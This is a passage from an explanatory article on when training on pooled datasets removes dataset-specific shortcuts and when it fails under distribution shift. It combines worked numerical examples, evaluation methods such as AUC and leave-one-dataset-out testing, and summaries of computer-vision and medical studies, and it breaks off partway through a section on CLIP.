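# Training on Pooled Datasets: When It Reduces Dataset-Specific Bias and When It Fails Under Distribution Shift

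## What pooling is meant to fix, and how success is measured

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, with a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Training adjusts the model so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Often all the examples come from one collection, assembled in one place with one set of instruments and habits. A model can then score well by learning features of the collection instead of the task. A common remedy is pooled training, in which developers merge several independently collected datasets and fit one model to all of them by minimising its average error. They hope that the quirks of one dataset will not recur in the others, so that only features relevant to the task stay useful across all of them.

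Each dataset in the pool is a source, such as a public benchmark, a hospital's records or a robotics laboratory's recordings. An unseen source is a dataset that contributed no training examples, such as the records of a hospital that buys the finished model. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data people later use it on.

### How a shortcut gets in

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on pasture but not on a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so grass predicted the label "cow" very well, and nothing in the training procedure favoured the animal over the background. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Image recognition researchers have long called the wider problem dataset bias.

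A second photographer's collection shows cows in barns and on muddy tracks, and horses on lawns. On the two collections combined, the grass rule makes many mistakes and a rule based on the animal's shape makes few. Training minimises the average error over both collections, so shape becomes the better feature to use.

The argument holds only if the second collection breaks the correlation, and collecting it independently does not guarantee that. Because cows graze, two photographers who have never met may both photograph them on grass, and merging their pictures then yields a bigger dataset with the same shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many shortcuts have natural origins like this and persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

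Other shortcuts come from how the data was collected. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it asked university students to donate blood for comparison. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet, without any information about the disease. Another hospital would be unlikely to recruit its comparison group this way. Pooling should therefore work best when a shortcut comes from how one dataset was collected, and worst when the same correlation appears wherever data is collected.

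Merged examples still carry traces of where they came from, here called source signal, and these can be very strong. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) merged 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources and trained a network to predict the source from the recording, age and sex. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. A model with that much source signal available can in effect keep a different rule for each source instead of finding one that works everywhere.

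### Three ways in which sources differ

Write x for the input, y for the label and p for probability.

Covariate shift, or a shift in inputs, changes p(x) but not p(y | x). For example, a classifier might be trained on photographs of cats and dogs and later applied to cartoons, where cats are still labeled "cat".

Prevalence is the share of examples with the positive label. A shift in prevalence changes p(y) but not p(x | y). In an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), infected people have the same features in two populations, but a larger share of one population is infected.

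Concept shift occurs when the same input gets a different label. For example, the same fizzy drink has different names in different parts of the United States. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example in which certain patchy shadows on chest X-rays might have been labeled "bacterial pneumonia" before 2020 and "COVID-19 pneumonia" afterwards.

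A shift in prevalence changes the correct prediction even when doctors label images the same way. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. In a hospital where half the patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has an 80% chance of having the disease. In a hospital where only 5% have it, the chance is about 17%. A model that gives the shadow the same probability in both hospitals must be wrong in at least one of them. To be right in both, it would also have to detect which hospital the image came from.

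Concept shift is worse for pooling because the merged data contain the same input with contradictory labels. Dive into Deep Learning describes the extreme case, in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same, so no method that uses only the new inputs can detect the change.

Real sources usually differ in several of these ways at once. In the electrocardiogram data, a label for slow heartbeat applies to about 38% of recordings in the largest source and under 1% in the smallest. The average age ranges from about 50 to 63 across sources, and one source uses a different diagnostic coding standard from the other four. *Beyond the Fold* (Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tabulates five face datasets labeled for individual muscle movements. One upper-lip movement is present in 64.8% of the examples in one dataset and 1.1% in another.

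### Three claims behind "pooling reduces bias"

The phrase can mean any of the following:

1. The pooled model does better on new examples from the sources in the pool.
2. It does better on an unseen source.
3. It does better for every subgroup, for instance for sick patients at each hospital as well as healthy ones.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a tumour detector on pooled tissue slides from several hospitals as part of *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts. The detector reached 93.2% accuracy on other slides from those hospitals, but only 70.3% on slides from a hospital outside the training set.

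The inference also fails in the other direction. A shortcut improves accuracy on the source it came from. The grass rule, for example, helps on every new picture from the first photographer. If pooling removes the shortcut, accuracy may rise on unseen sources and fall on the original source.

Koh and colleagues also tested a model that classifies land use in satellite images. It was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. This gap appeared only when the test images also came from later years than the training images. So even a careful check of every subgroup inside the pool may miss a gap that emerges under a second shift.

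### AUC and worst-group accuracy

Many classifiers output a score, and someone must choose a cut-off above which the score counts as positive. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on that choice. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it in medicine as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

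Suppose three sick patients have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy ones have 0.6 and 0.2. They form six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Copying each healthy patient ten times would lower the prevalence but leave the AUC at 5/6, which makes AUC convenient for comparing sources with different prevalence.

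A model can rank patients well in a new source, and so have a high AUC, even when its old cut-off no longer works there. When Hinduja and colleagues held out one face collection, their model's AUC for raised cheeks was 0.837, but its F1 score was only 0.419. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds, both at a fixed cut-off.

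Worst-group accuracy deals with a different blind spot. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Here is an invented case with 100 patients in two groups:

| | Right before pooling | Right after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (90 patients) | 72 (80%) | 81 (90%) |
| Group B (10 patients) | 8 (80%) | 5 (50%) |
| All patients | 80 (80%) | 86 (86%) |

Average accuracy rises by six points even though worst-group accuracy falls by thirty, because Group B is so small that its losses have little effect on the average.

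The same thing happens in real experiments, though the effect is smaller. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity portraits. Blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. With default settings, the network's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. A stronger penalty on large weights raised the average to 95.8% but lowered the worst group's accuracy to 37.8%. This experiment changed the training settings rather than the number of sources, but any intervention, including pooling, can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on the worst group.

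Later work still finds large accuracy gaps between groups under standard training. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports 81.08% average accuracy on a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, but 34.41% on one of the groups where the background misleads. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models classified nearly everything correctly in the two groups where the shortcut worked and almost nothing in the two where it did not, for an average of about 50% across the four groups.

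### The in-pool test and the leave-one-dataset-out test

An in-pool test uses held-out examples from the same sources as the training data. Researchers usually merge all the sources, shuffle the examples and split them into equal parts. They then train on all parts but one and test on the remaining part, repeating this until every part has been used for testing.

This is the right test when several hospitals build a model together for use in those same hospitals, as Leinonen and colleagues note. It also shows whether a single model can fit all the sources. It cannot expose a shortcut that holds across the merged data, because the test examples contain the same shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons, in which the training images always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A network could pass a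 test on similar images by using shape, size or position. When the researchers moved the objects, their network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in language models of the period. Some predicted "contradiction" whenever a sentence contained a word like "never", and ordinary test sets failed to reveal this.

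In the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test, researchers train on all sources but one, measure performance on the one left out, and repeat for every source. Medical researchers call this leave-source-out cross-validation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) takes the procedure from older work on generalising across domains, applies it to detectors of malicious prompts, and measures how far in-pool scores exceed LODO scores.

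Leinonen and colleagues checked how well each test predicts performance at a new hospital. They trained on four of their five electrocardiogram sources, measured the AUC on the fifth, and compared it with two estimates made from the four training sources alone. They repeated this with each source held out in turn. For their residual network, a standard deep-learning design, the in-pool estimate was on average 0.112 too high, and the leave-source-out estimate was 0.006 too low. However, the individual leave-source-out errors were more scattered, and for a second network, a transformer, the typical size of the error was nearly the same under both methods (0.048 and 0.045). Leave-source-out testing removes most of the optimism, but with five sources its estimate is still noisy.

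LODO has other limits. With only two or three sources, withholding one removes much of the variety in the training data, so LODO may underestimate the performance of the final model, which trains on every source. The result also depends on which sources are available. Three of the five electrocardiogram sources are Chinese, and a good score on a withheld Chinese source is weak evidence that the model will work at a hospital in Brazil. If cows appear on grass in every source, a model that identifies cows by the grass will pass LODO as easily as an in-pool test. Like any average, a LODO average can also hide a subgroup on which the model fails.

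Merging scores from different withheld sources can also lower the AUC, even when the classifier ranks the examples within each source perfectly. Suppose that in one source the positive example scores 0.9 and the negative 0.8, and in another the positive scores 0.3 and the negative 0.2. Each source has a perfect AUC of 1. When the four scores are merged, the positive at 0.3 falls below the negative at 0.8, so the AUC drops to 0.75. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found a similar drop with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One type had an average AUC of 0.844 within sources and 0.747 when the researchers merged the scores. They could calculate these figures for only seven of their 29 datasets, because AUC requires both classes and the rest contained only one.

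### More data or more varied data

A good LODO score shows that a pooled model works on unseen sources, but not that pooling is the reason. To test whether pooling helped, researchers have to train another model on a single source and compare the two on the same withheld source.

Even then, the comparison usually doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because pooling also adds examples. The smallest electrocardiogram source has 6,110 recordings, and merging it with three of the others gives 80,164, about thirteen times as many. If the pooled model does better, the cause could be the different hospitals or just the extra recordings, since more examples tend to improve a model even when they all come from one place.

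A fair test of whether variety helps keeps the total number of training examples fixed. If two hospitals each have 10,000 examples available, the test compares a model trained on 10,000 from the first with one trained on 5,000 from each. Koh and colleagues take a similar precaution when they compare familiar and unfamiliar test data. To measure how much a model would gain from seeing the test domains in training, they replace some training examples with examples from those domains instead of enlarging the training set. Merging can also change prevalence, and researchers can remove that difference by balancing, or resampling the sources until each has the same prevalence.

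When the total is fixed at 20,000 records, the mixed model sees only half as many examples from the first hospital, so it may do worse there than a model trained on 20,000 of that hospital's records. A hospital deciding whether to add a partner's records would keep all its own, so the relevant comparison for it is between training on its 20,000 records and training on those plus the partner's 10,000. But if the larger set does better, the hospital still can't tell whether another 10,000 of its own records would have helped as much.

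## A worked model of how pooling cancels a shortcut or creates one

The example of the two photographers can show, with exact numbers, when pooling removes a shortcut. Suppose each collection is half cows and half horses. A model sees two features of each picture, and each feature points to one of the animals. The true feature is the animal's shape. Many pictures are blurred, so shape points to the right animal only 80% of the time in every source. The artefact is the background, where grass points to "cow" and anything else to "horse". In source 1, the first photographer's collection, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent.

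### One source

The best rule for independent features adds up their evidence in log-odds. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p contributes ln(p / (1 − p)) towards the animal it points to. Shape contributes ln(0.80 / 0.20), or about 1.39, and the background contributes ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94. Because the background contributes more, the best rule always picks the animal that the background points to, even when shape points to the other one.

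This rule scores 95% in source 1. It scores only 50% on pictures by a third photographer, who photographs cows and horses on grass equally often, while a rule based on shape would still score 80% there. More pictures from source 1 would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

### A second source

Source 2 is an equally large collection in which most cows are in barns and most horses are on lawns, so the background agrees with the label only 15% of the time. When we merge the two sources, the background agrees (95% + 15%) / 2 = 55% of the time, which is worth only 0.20 in log-odds. Shape now outweighs background whenever the two disagree, so the best rule follows shape and scores 80% in source 1, in source 2 and on the third photographer's pictures.

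Regularisation usually means penalising large weights, which discourages a model from relying on patterns that won't recur in new data. Here the second source has that effect, so pooling regularises in this sense.

However, the pooled model is less accurate on each training source than a model trained on that source alone. The model trained on source 1 scores 95% there, and the model trained on source 2 learns the reversed background rule and scores 85% there. On the new source, the pooled model scores thirty points higher than either. Someone who looked only at in-pool accuracy would therefore keep two separate models.

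If the background agrees with the label 85% of the time in source 2, it agrees 90% of the time in the pooled data, a log-odds of 2.20, and the model still learns the shortcut. It scores 95% on source 1 and 85% on source 2, but only 50% on the third photographer's pictures.

The leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test is misleading in both cases. When the shortcut survives pooling, a model trained on either source does well on the other, and the LODO average is 90%. When pooling cancels the shortcut, each single-source model still applies its own background rule to the other source, so the scores are 15% and 5%, although the model trained on both would have scored 80% anywhere. With only two sources, LODO never tests a model that has seen how they differ.

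Even at 55%, the background still affects the model's probabilities. On grass, the model gives a cow-shaped animal an 83% chance of being a cow, compared with 77% elsewhere. In *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, Xu, Gu and Fang (2024) prove a general version of this for an idealised problem, in which a model recovers a hidden matrix from linear measurements. Ordinary training on pooled data converges to the true signal plus the average of the sources' spurious signals, so the spurious signals cancel more completely the closer their average is to zero. They also prove that training in large steps, each on data from a single source, can remove the spurious part even when its average is not zero, provided that the spurious signal varies a lot between sources relative to its average.

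### When the model can tell the sources apart

Suppose the second photographer's camera gives every picture a yellow tint. The model can now learn a two-part rule: follow the background in untinted pictures, and predict the opposite of what the background suggests in tinted ones. This rule scores 95% in source 1 and 85% in source 2, or 90% in the pool. Shape alone scores 80%, so a model trained to minimise average error learns the two-part rule. On the third photographer's pictures, that rule scores 50%, with or without a tint.

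| Training data | What the best rule follows | Source 1 | Source 2 | Third photographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 alone | Background | 95% | not in training | 50% |
| Both, background agrees 15% in source 2 | Shape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both, background agrees 85% in source 2 | Background | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Both, 15% in source 2, tint visible | Background in source 1, its reverse in source 2 | 95% | 85% | 50% |

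The last two rows have identical scores, even though the second source broke the correlation in the last one. There, the model kept using the shortcut by distinguishing which source each picture came from.

### Unequal prevalence

Pooling can also create a shortcut that neither source contains. Ignoring shape and background for now, suppose two equally large collections, A and B, contain 40% and 10% cows, and the rest are horses. In the pool, 80% of the cows but only 40% of the horses come from A. A model that scores every picture from A higher than every picture from B therefore ranks cows above horses more often than chance.

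The AUC of such a model follows from its definition, with ties counting as half. A random cow outranks a random horse if the cow comes from A and the horse from B, which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The two tie if they come from the same source, which has probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. The AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. In general:

AUC = (1 + P(source A given positive) − P(source A given negative)) / 2

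Within A or B alone, every picture has the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. Accuracy would not have shown this. "Horse" is the best guess in both collections, so accuracy is 75% whether or not the model uses the source.

The model can also use shape, which alone has an AUC of 0.80, both in the pool and within each source. Combining shape with knowledge of the source raises the AUC to 0.86 in the pool but leaves it at 0.80 within each source. The extra 0.06 comes entirely from comparing pictures in A with pictures in B.

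This is real information inside the pool, since a blurred animal in A is more likely to be a cow. But if a new photographer's camera has the same tint as B's, the model rates the pictures as probable horses, even if most of them show cows. Balancing the prevalence across A and B removes the incentive to use the tint, because the two probabilities in the formula become equal and the AUC returns to 0.50. The pneumonia detectors in a later section show the same effect in real hospitals.

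### Conflicting labels

Suppose 10% of the pictures in each source show a cow and a horse together. The photographer for source 1 labels them "cow", and the photographer for source 2 labels them "horse". A rule that cannot tell the sources apart gets each such picture right in one source and wrong in the other, so it averages 50% on them. If the sources are the same size, its overall accuracy cannot exceed 0.90 + 0.05 = 95%, even if it gets every other picture right. If source 1 supplies four-fifths of the pool, the best rule matches source 1's labels and scores 100% there, 90% in source 2 and 98% on average. More data does not raise these limits.

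How common such conflicts are depends on the kind of data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 169 cases in which a model of census or traffic tables lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when applied to another place or year. In at least 80% of them, most of the loss came from concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. A model of Californian incomes lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and they attribute 89% of that loss to concept shift. They expect less of it in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. A census table leaves out local wages and prices, so two people with the same entries can have quite different incomes.

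Changing a source's weight doesn't solve the problem for every input at once. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, describe pooling as a vote at each input. The strength of a source's vote is the input's frequency in that source multiplied by how far its labels for that input lean one way. If the target population's vote for an input is +0.2 and the added source's vote is −0.3, the wrong label becomes the majority label for that input once the added source has more than 40% of the weight. This threshold varies by input, so a source with only a third of the weight still outvotes the target on an input that is three times as common in the source as in the target, if their labels are equally one-sided. Reducing the source's weight enough to prevent this also reduces its contribution on inputs where it agrees with the target.

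### Conditions for pooling to help

For pooling to cancel a shortcut and so help on an unseen source, the model requires the following:

1. At least one source breaks the shortcut. With two equal sources, the background has to agree with the label less than 65% of the time in source 2, so that the pooled figure falls below the 80% of the true feature. An uninformative background is enough, and it need not be reversed.
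2. That source is large enough. If its background agrees 15% of the time, it has to make up at least 19% of the pool. If its background is uninformative, it has to make up a third. A source can also be too large: above 94% of the pool, the reversed background rule of source 2 takes over.
3. The source signal is weak. Suppose the model guesses the source with equal accuracy in both collections, and its mistakes are unrelated to the animal, shape or background. Once more than 81% of its guesses are right, the best rule goes back to following the background in pictures that look like source 1. Above 94%, it stops using shape altogether. The network that guessed the source of electrocardiograms was right more often than that, with five sources to choose from.
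4. Prevalence is similar across the sources, or developers balance them before training.
5. The sources give the same input the same label.
6. The true feature works in the unseen source too. The 80% on the third photographer's pictures assumes that they are no more blurred than the others.

### A general error bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a guarantee that does not depend on any particular set of features. Call the unseen source the target. Let ĥ be the rule that training on several sources picks, and h₀ the best rule for the target among those the model could learn. With high probability,

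target error of ĥ ≤ target error of h₀ + S + 2γ + D

S is the error from having a limited sample. Up to constants, it equals √(Σ αⱼ² / βⱼ) × √((d log m + log(1/δ)) / m), where m is the total number of training examples, βⱼ is the share that comes from source j, αⱼ is the weight that training gives to source j, d measures how complex the available rules are, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Plain pooling weights every example equally, so αⱼ = βⱼ. The sum then takes its lowest possible value, 1, which minimizes S for a given m.

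γ measures conflict. For any single rule, add its error on the target to its average error on the weighted pool. γ is the lowest total that any available rule achieves. If no rule works well on both, γ is large.

D measures how much the inputs differ between the pool and the target, without using labels. Any two rules the model could learn disagree with each other at some rate in the pool and at some rate in the target. D is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs of rules.

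In the photographer example, when the shortcut cancels, the shape rule and the background rule disagree on 47% of pooled pictures and 50% of the third photographer's, so D is 0.06. When the shortcut survives, they disagree on only 26% of pooled pictures, and D is 0.48. Ben-David and colleagues also give a version of the bound that measures the distance from each source to the target separately and averages the results. That average is 0.48 in both cases. It misses the cancellation because a mixture of sources can resemble the target much more closely than any single source does.

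However, the bound's numerical value is useless here. Shape is wrong 20% of the time in both the pool and the target, so γ is 0.40. Even with unlimited data and successful cancellation, the bound on the error is 0.20 + 0.80 + 0.06 = 1.06, or more than 100%, while the actual error is 20%. The bound is this loose because γ counts blur, which no rule can avoid, as if it were a conflict between the sources. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) similarly objects that bounds of this family are practical only when the input fully determines the label, and adds that the divergence is hard to estimate.

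Measuring γ also requires labelled examples from the target, which a developer facing an unseen source doesn't have. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that γ was negligible when they applied their theory to product reviews. This is plausible for reviews, since "excellent" is praise for both a book and a deep fryer, but it assumes there is none of the concept shift that Liu and colleagues found in most of their cases.

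The bound is an upper limit on average error, so a high value doesn't show that pooling will fail, and a low value gives little information about error on a small subgroup. It also assumes that training finds the rule with the lowest training error, and it doesn't determine which rule training will produce when several fit the training data perfectly.

### Shortcuts that win against a perfect rule

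So far the model has relied on the shortcut only when it predicted the label better than shape did. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a model can rely on the shortcut even when the true feature always predicts the label correctly. They generated 1,000 training examples, each with a label of +1 or −1 and 300 input numbers. One number always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, matched the label's sign 90% of the time and was ten times larger. The remaining 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model by gradient descent on the log-loss, the standard training objective for classifiers.

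The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. A model that used only the perfect feature would have scored 100% on both.

This happens because training with the log-loss keeps adjusting the weights even after the model classifies the examples correctly. An example's margin is the size of the model's score in the direction of the right label. The log-loss keeps falling as margins grow and never reaches zero, so training continues to enlarge them. On data that a linear rule can separate perfectly, training is known to approach the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Because the shortcut is ten times larger than the true feature, a small weight on it produces a large margin for the 90% of examples where it is right.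 The model gets the other 10% right by memorising their noise, which does not recur in new data. On test examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, the model was right only about 30% of the time.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise features, and exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training data. Pooling can help by raising the share of exceptions. In the photographers' pool where the shortcut survives, exceptions make up 10% of the pictures, as in this experiment, compared with 45% in the pool where it cancels. Memorising that many exceptions would take larger weights. The theorem doesn't cover a 45% share, so it doesn't prove that pooling is safe in that case.

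The same analysis suggests that balancing the data by giving rare examples extra weight leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. Discarding common examples does change it and may reduce reliance on the shortcut, but the smaller dataset is easier to overfit. Puli and colleagues also tried loss functions that discourage very large margins. On bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, these raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% without data from a second source.

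### Predicting what an added source is worth

If two sources follow the same distribution, the value of adding one to the other depends only on their sizes. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, measure that value by the proportional fall in excess risk, which is the error above the lowest achievable level. Adding n₂ examples to an existing n₁ reduces excess risk by a fraction n₂ / (n₁ + n₂). A hospital that doubles its data therefore halves its excess risk, and a second addition of the same size removes a third of what is left.

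When the sources differ, adding more source data helps only up to a limit. Chen and Feng study a family of problems in which the boundary between the classes is at a slightly different angle in the added source than in the target. They prove that m source examples help as much as about s² / (1/m + τ²) target examples, up to constant factors, where s is the strength of the useful signal in the source and τ limits how far its boundary may be tilted. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, 100 source examples help as much as about 50 target examples, and an infinite number help as much as about 100. The limit exists because more source examples reduce uncertainty about the source but not about how it relates to the target.

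Adding a large source that differs from the target can therefore be worse than adding none. *CTRL Your Shift* (2025) is one of several works to reach this result. It finds that the error from a shifted source grows with both its share of the training data and the size of the shift. Ben-David and colleagues calculated a cut-off of about 3,130 labelled target examples, using values close to those in their product-review data. Once a developer has that many, their bound is lower if the other source is ignored entirely, even if it is infinitely large. With fewer target examples, the other source is worth using, but only if it is big enough.

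Zhang and Rothenhäusler propose a "data usefulness coefficient" that developers could calculate before paying for labels. It ranges from 0 to 1 and uses summary statistics of the inputs, such as average age, to predict how much new data would reduce excess risk. It measures whether the new data would move the training set towards the target, so a source that resembles the target can still score low if existing data already covers what it offers. In one test, they wanted to predict income in California but had survey data from only 30 adults there. The coefficient was higher for data from New York or New Jersey than for data from Pennsylvania or Ohio, and adding data from states with higher coefficients generally gave lower test error.

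The method assumes that populations differ through many small random changes, so that the size of the shift in inputs indicates the size of the shift in labelling. Photographing every cow in a barn is a single large, systematic change, and the coefficient has no guarantee in that case. A shift in inputs also does not always matter much. In the simulations in *When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025), adding older records under a shift in inputs alone made little difference to performance, while concept shift could make the added records harmful. Yao, Tang and colleagues also examined 12 years of student records from 23 American community colleges and found that concept shift was a main reason why longer histories gave worse predictions of who would stay enrolled.

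Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that no algorithm that chooses which sources to keep by inspecting their labelled data can always do as well as one that is told which sources are most relevant. This holds even if every source has the same best rule, and however many examples each contains. The proof requires the number of sources to grow faster than exponentially with the number of examples in each, so it doesn't rule out success with five hospitals. In the case used for the proof, plain pooling is close to the best that any algorithm can do from the data alone. In another example, one source is informative and all the others have coin-flip labels. The error of pooling then stays high as the sources grow, while an algorithm that keeps only rules compatible with every source finds the right answer.

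## Merged collections of everyday images

Computer-vision researchers have run the imaginary two-photographer comparison on real collections. Many groups had assembled labelled photographs of the same everyday objects, so researchers could easily train a model on one collection and test it on another.

### Telling photograph collections apart

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured source signal by training a simple linear classifier to name which of twelve collections a picture came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. Trained on 1,000 pictures from each collection, it was right on 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures. The classifier succeeded partly because the collections had different purposes, so some contained mostly street scenes and others single objects. But a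 classifier could also identify which of five collections a cropped picture of a car came from, with 61% accuracy compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had cars seen from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

To see whether such differences affected recognition, Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six collections, using the same number of pictures each time, and tested each one on all six. They measured average precision, which is 100% when every picture with a car ranks above every picture without one. It averaged 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5% when they did not. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, but the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

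These drops partly reflect how hard each test set is. A person classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other collections (33.9%) than on ImageNet (20.7%), mainly because two of the others were very easy.

Some of the trouble came from the negative examples, the pictures without cars, because each collection contains only a small sample of the things a detector must distinguish from cars. When Torralba and Efros drew the negative test examples from all six collections, car detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC lost between 16% and 20% of their average precision. They suggested borrowing negative examples from other collections, which is a partial form of pooling.

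They also calculated an exchange rate between collections. If a classifier needs n/α pictures from another collection to perform as well as it does with n pictures from the test set's own collection, each picture from the other collection is worth α of an original one. Every rate between different collections was below 1. On the PASCAL VOC test, a LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars. A modest improvement over training on PASCAL VOC's 1,250 cars would take about ten times as many PASCAL cars, or roughly 50,000 LabelMe cars.

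Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, then tested pooling directly by merging four of these collections and training one linear car classifier on the result. Its average precision on the four test sets was 0.699, compared with 0.743 for four separate classifiers, and it did worse on each set. The pool included every separate classifier's training examples, so extra data made the results worse, as it did in the photographers' own collections. However, Khosla and colleagues did not report how the separate classifiers did on an unseen collection, so their experiment cannot show whether pooling helped there.

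They recovered the loss with a classifier that has one set of weights, w, shared by all collections, and a correction Δᵢ for each collection i. It uses w + Δᵢ on pictures from collection i. Training penalises large corrections and requires w alone to work reasonably well on every collection. With the corrections, average precision rose to 0.742. On an unseen collection, which has no correction, they used w alone and beat plain pooling by 2.8 percentage points on average across five kinds of object. A later section compares other special training methods with plain pooling.

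### Large web collections

Collections have since grown from thousands of pictures to billions, and their makers have tried to cover the visual world more evenly. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of guessing which collection a picture came from, using three of these collections: YFCC, from the photo site Flickr; CC, captioned pictures from across the web; and DataComp, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a network on a million pictures from each. It identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples without a time limit. With six collections, the network's accuracy was 69.2%, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

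Liu and He checked several simple explanations. Shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels destroys most traces of file compression, but the network still matched 68.4% of them to the right one of the three collections. When they split a single collection at random into three parts, a network could memorise which part each training picture belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new pictures. So the network must have found real differences between the collections, although Liu and He could not say exactly what they were.

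A network can also learn features that reveal an image's source without being trained to identify it. Liu and He tested a network trained only to fill in hidden patches of images from the three collections. A linear classifier identified the source from the network's internal features 78.4% of the time. A pooled model could use this signal like the yellow tint in the worked model, and chest X-rays carry a similar signal.

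Liu and He also compared a mix of six collections with each collection alone. They kept the total number of pictures fixed by taking a sixth of the mix from each collection. They used contrastive learning because the collections share no labels, which ruled out comparing accuracy on a shared task. In contrastive learning, a network receives two altered versions of each picture and has to match them among versions of many other pictures. The table gives the loss on new pictures (lower is better).

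| Test set | Trained on its own collection | Trained on the mix | Trained on the best other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 1.761 | 1.940 | 1.941 (ImageNet) |
| CC | 1.759 | 1.841 | 1.891 (DataComp) |
| DataComp | 1.772 | 1.822 | 1.787 (LAION) |
| WIT (Wikipedia) | 1.742 | 1.915 | 2.012 (CC) |
| LAION | 1.779 | 1.847 | 1.801 (DataComp) |
| ImageNet | 1.742 | 1.860 | 1.970 (CC) |

Averaged over the six test sets, the mix had the lowest loss, 1.871, followed by CC with 1.912. But on each test set, the network trained on that set's own collection did better than the one trained on the mix. The network trained on LAION also beat the mix on DataComp, and the one trained on DataComp beat it on LAION. Both collections come from Common Crawl. Liu and He repeated the experiment with the patch-filling task. The mix again had the best average, 0.376 against 0.378 for CC, and no network beat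 the one trained on the test set's own collection, though two tied with it on DataComp.

These results only show how the mix performs on sources included in the pool. A sixth of the mix came from each test set's own collection, while a network trained on one collection had that advantage on only one of the six test sets. On YFCC, the advantage made almost no difference, since the mix did no better than a network trained only on ImageNet, with no YFCC pictures. The losses are also an indirect measure, because a network with a low contrastive loss can tell pictures apart but may still be poor at naming what is in them.

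### Mixing sources for CLIP

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) could test their models on a common task. They studied CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures to match images with text. It can classify a picture without further training by choosing the class name that matches best. They trained small versions of CLIP on six web sources of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures each: YFCC, LAION, a version of CC, Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock.

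All the tests used ImageNet classes. One test set contained ordinary ImageNet photographs. Four others contained, respectively, new photographs collected in the same way, sketches, artistic renditions such as sculptures and paintings, and images of objects in unusual positions and places. None of the six sources was built from these test sets, so this comparison is closer to a test on unseen sources than Liu and He's.

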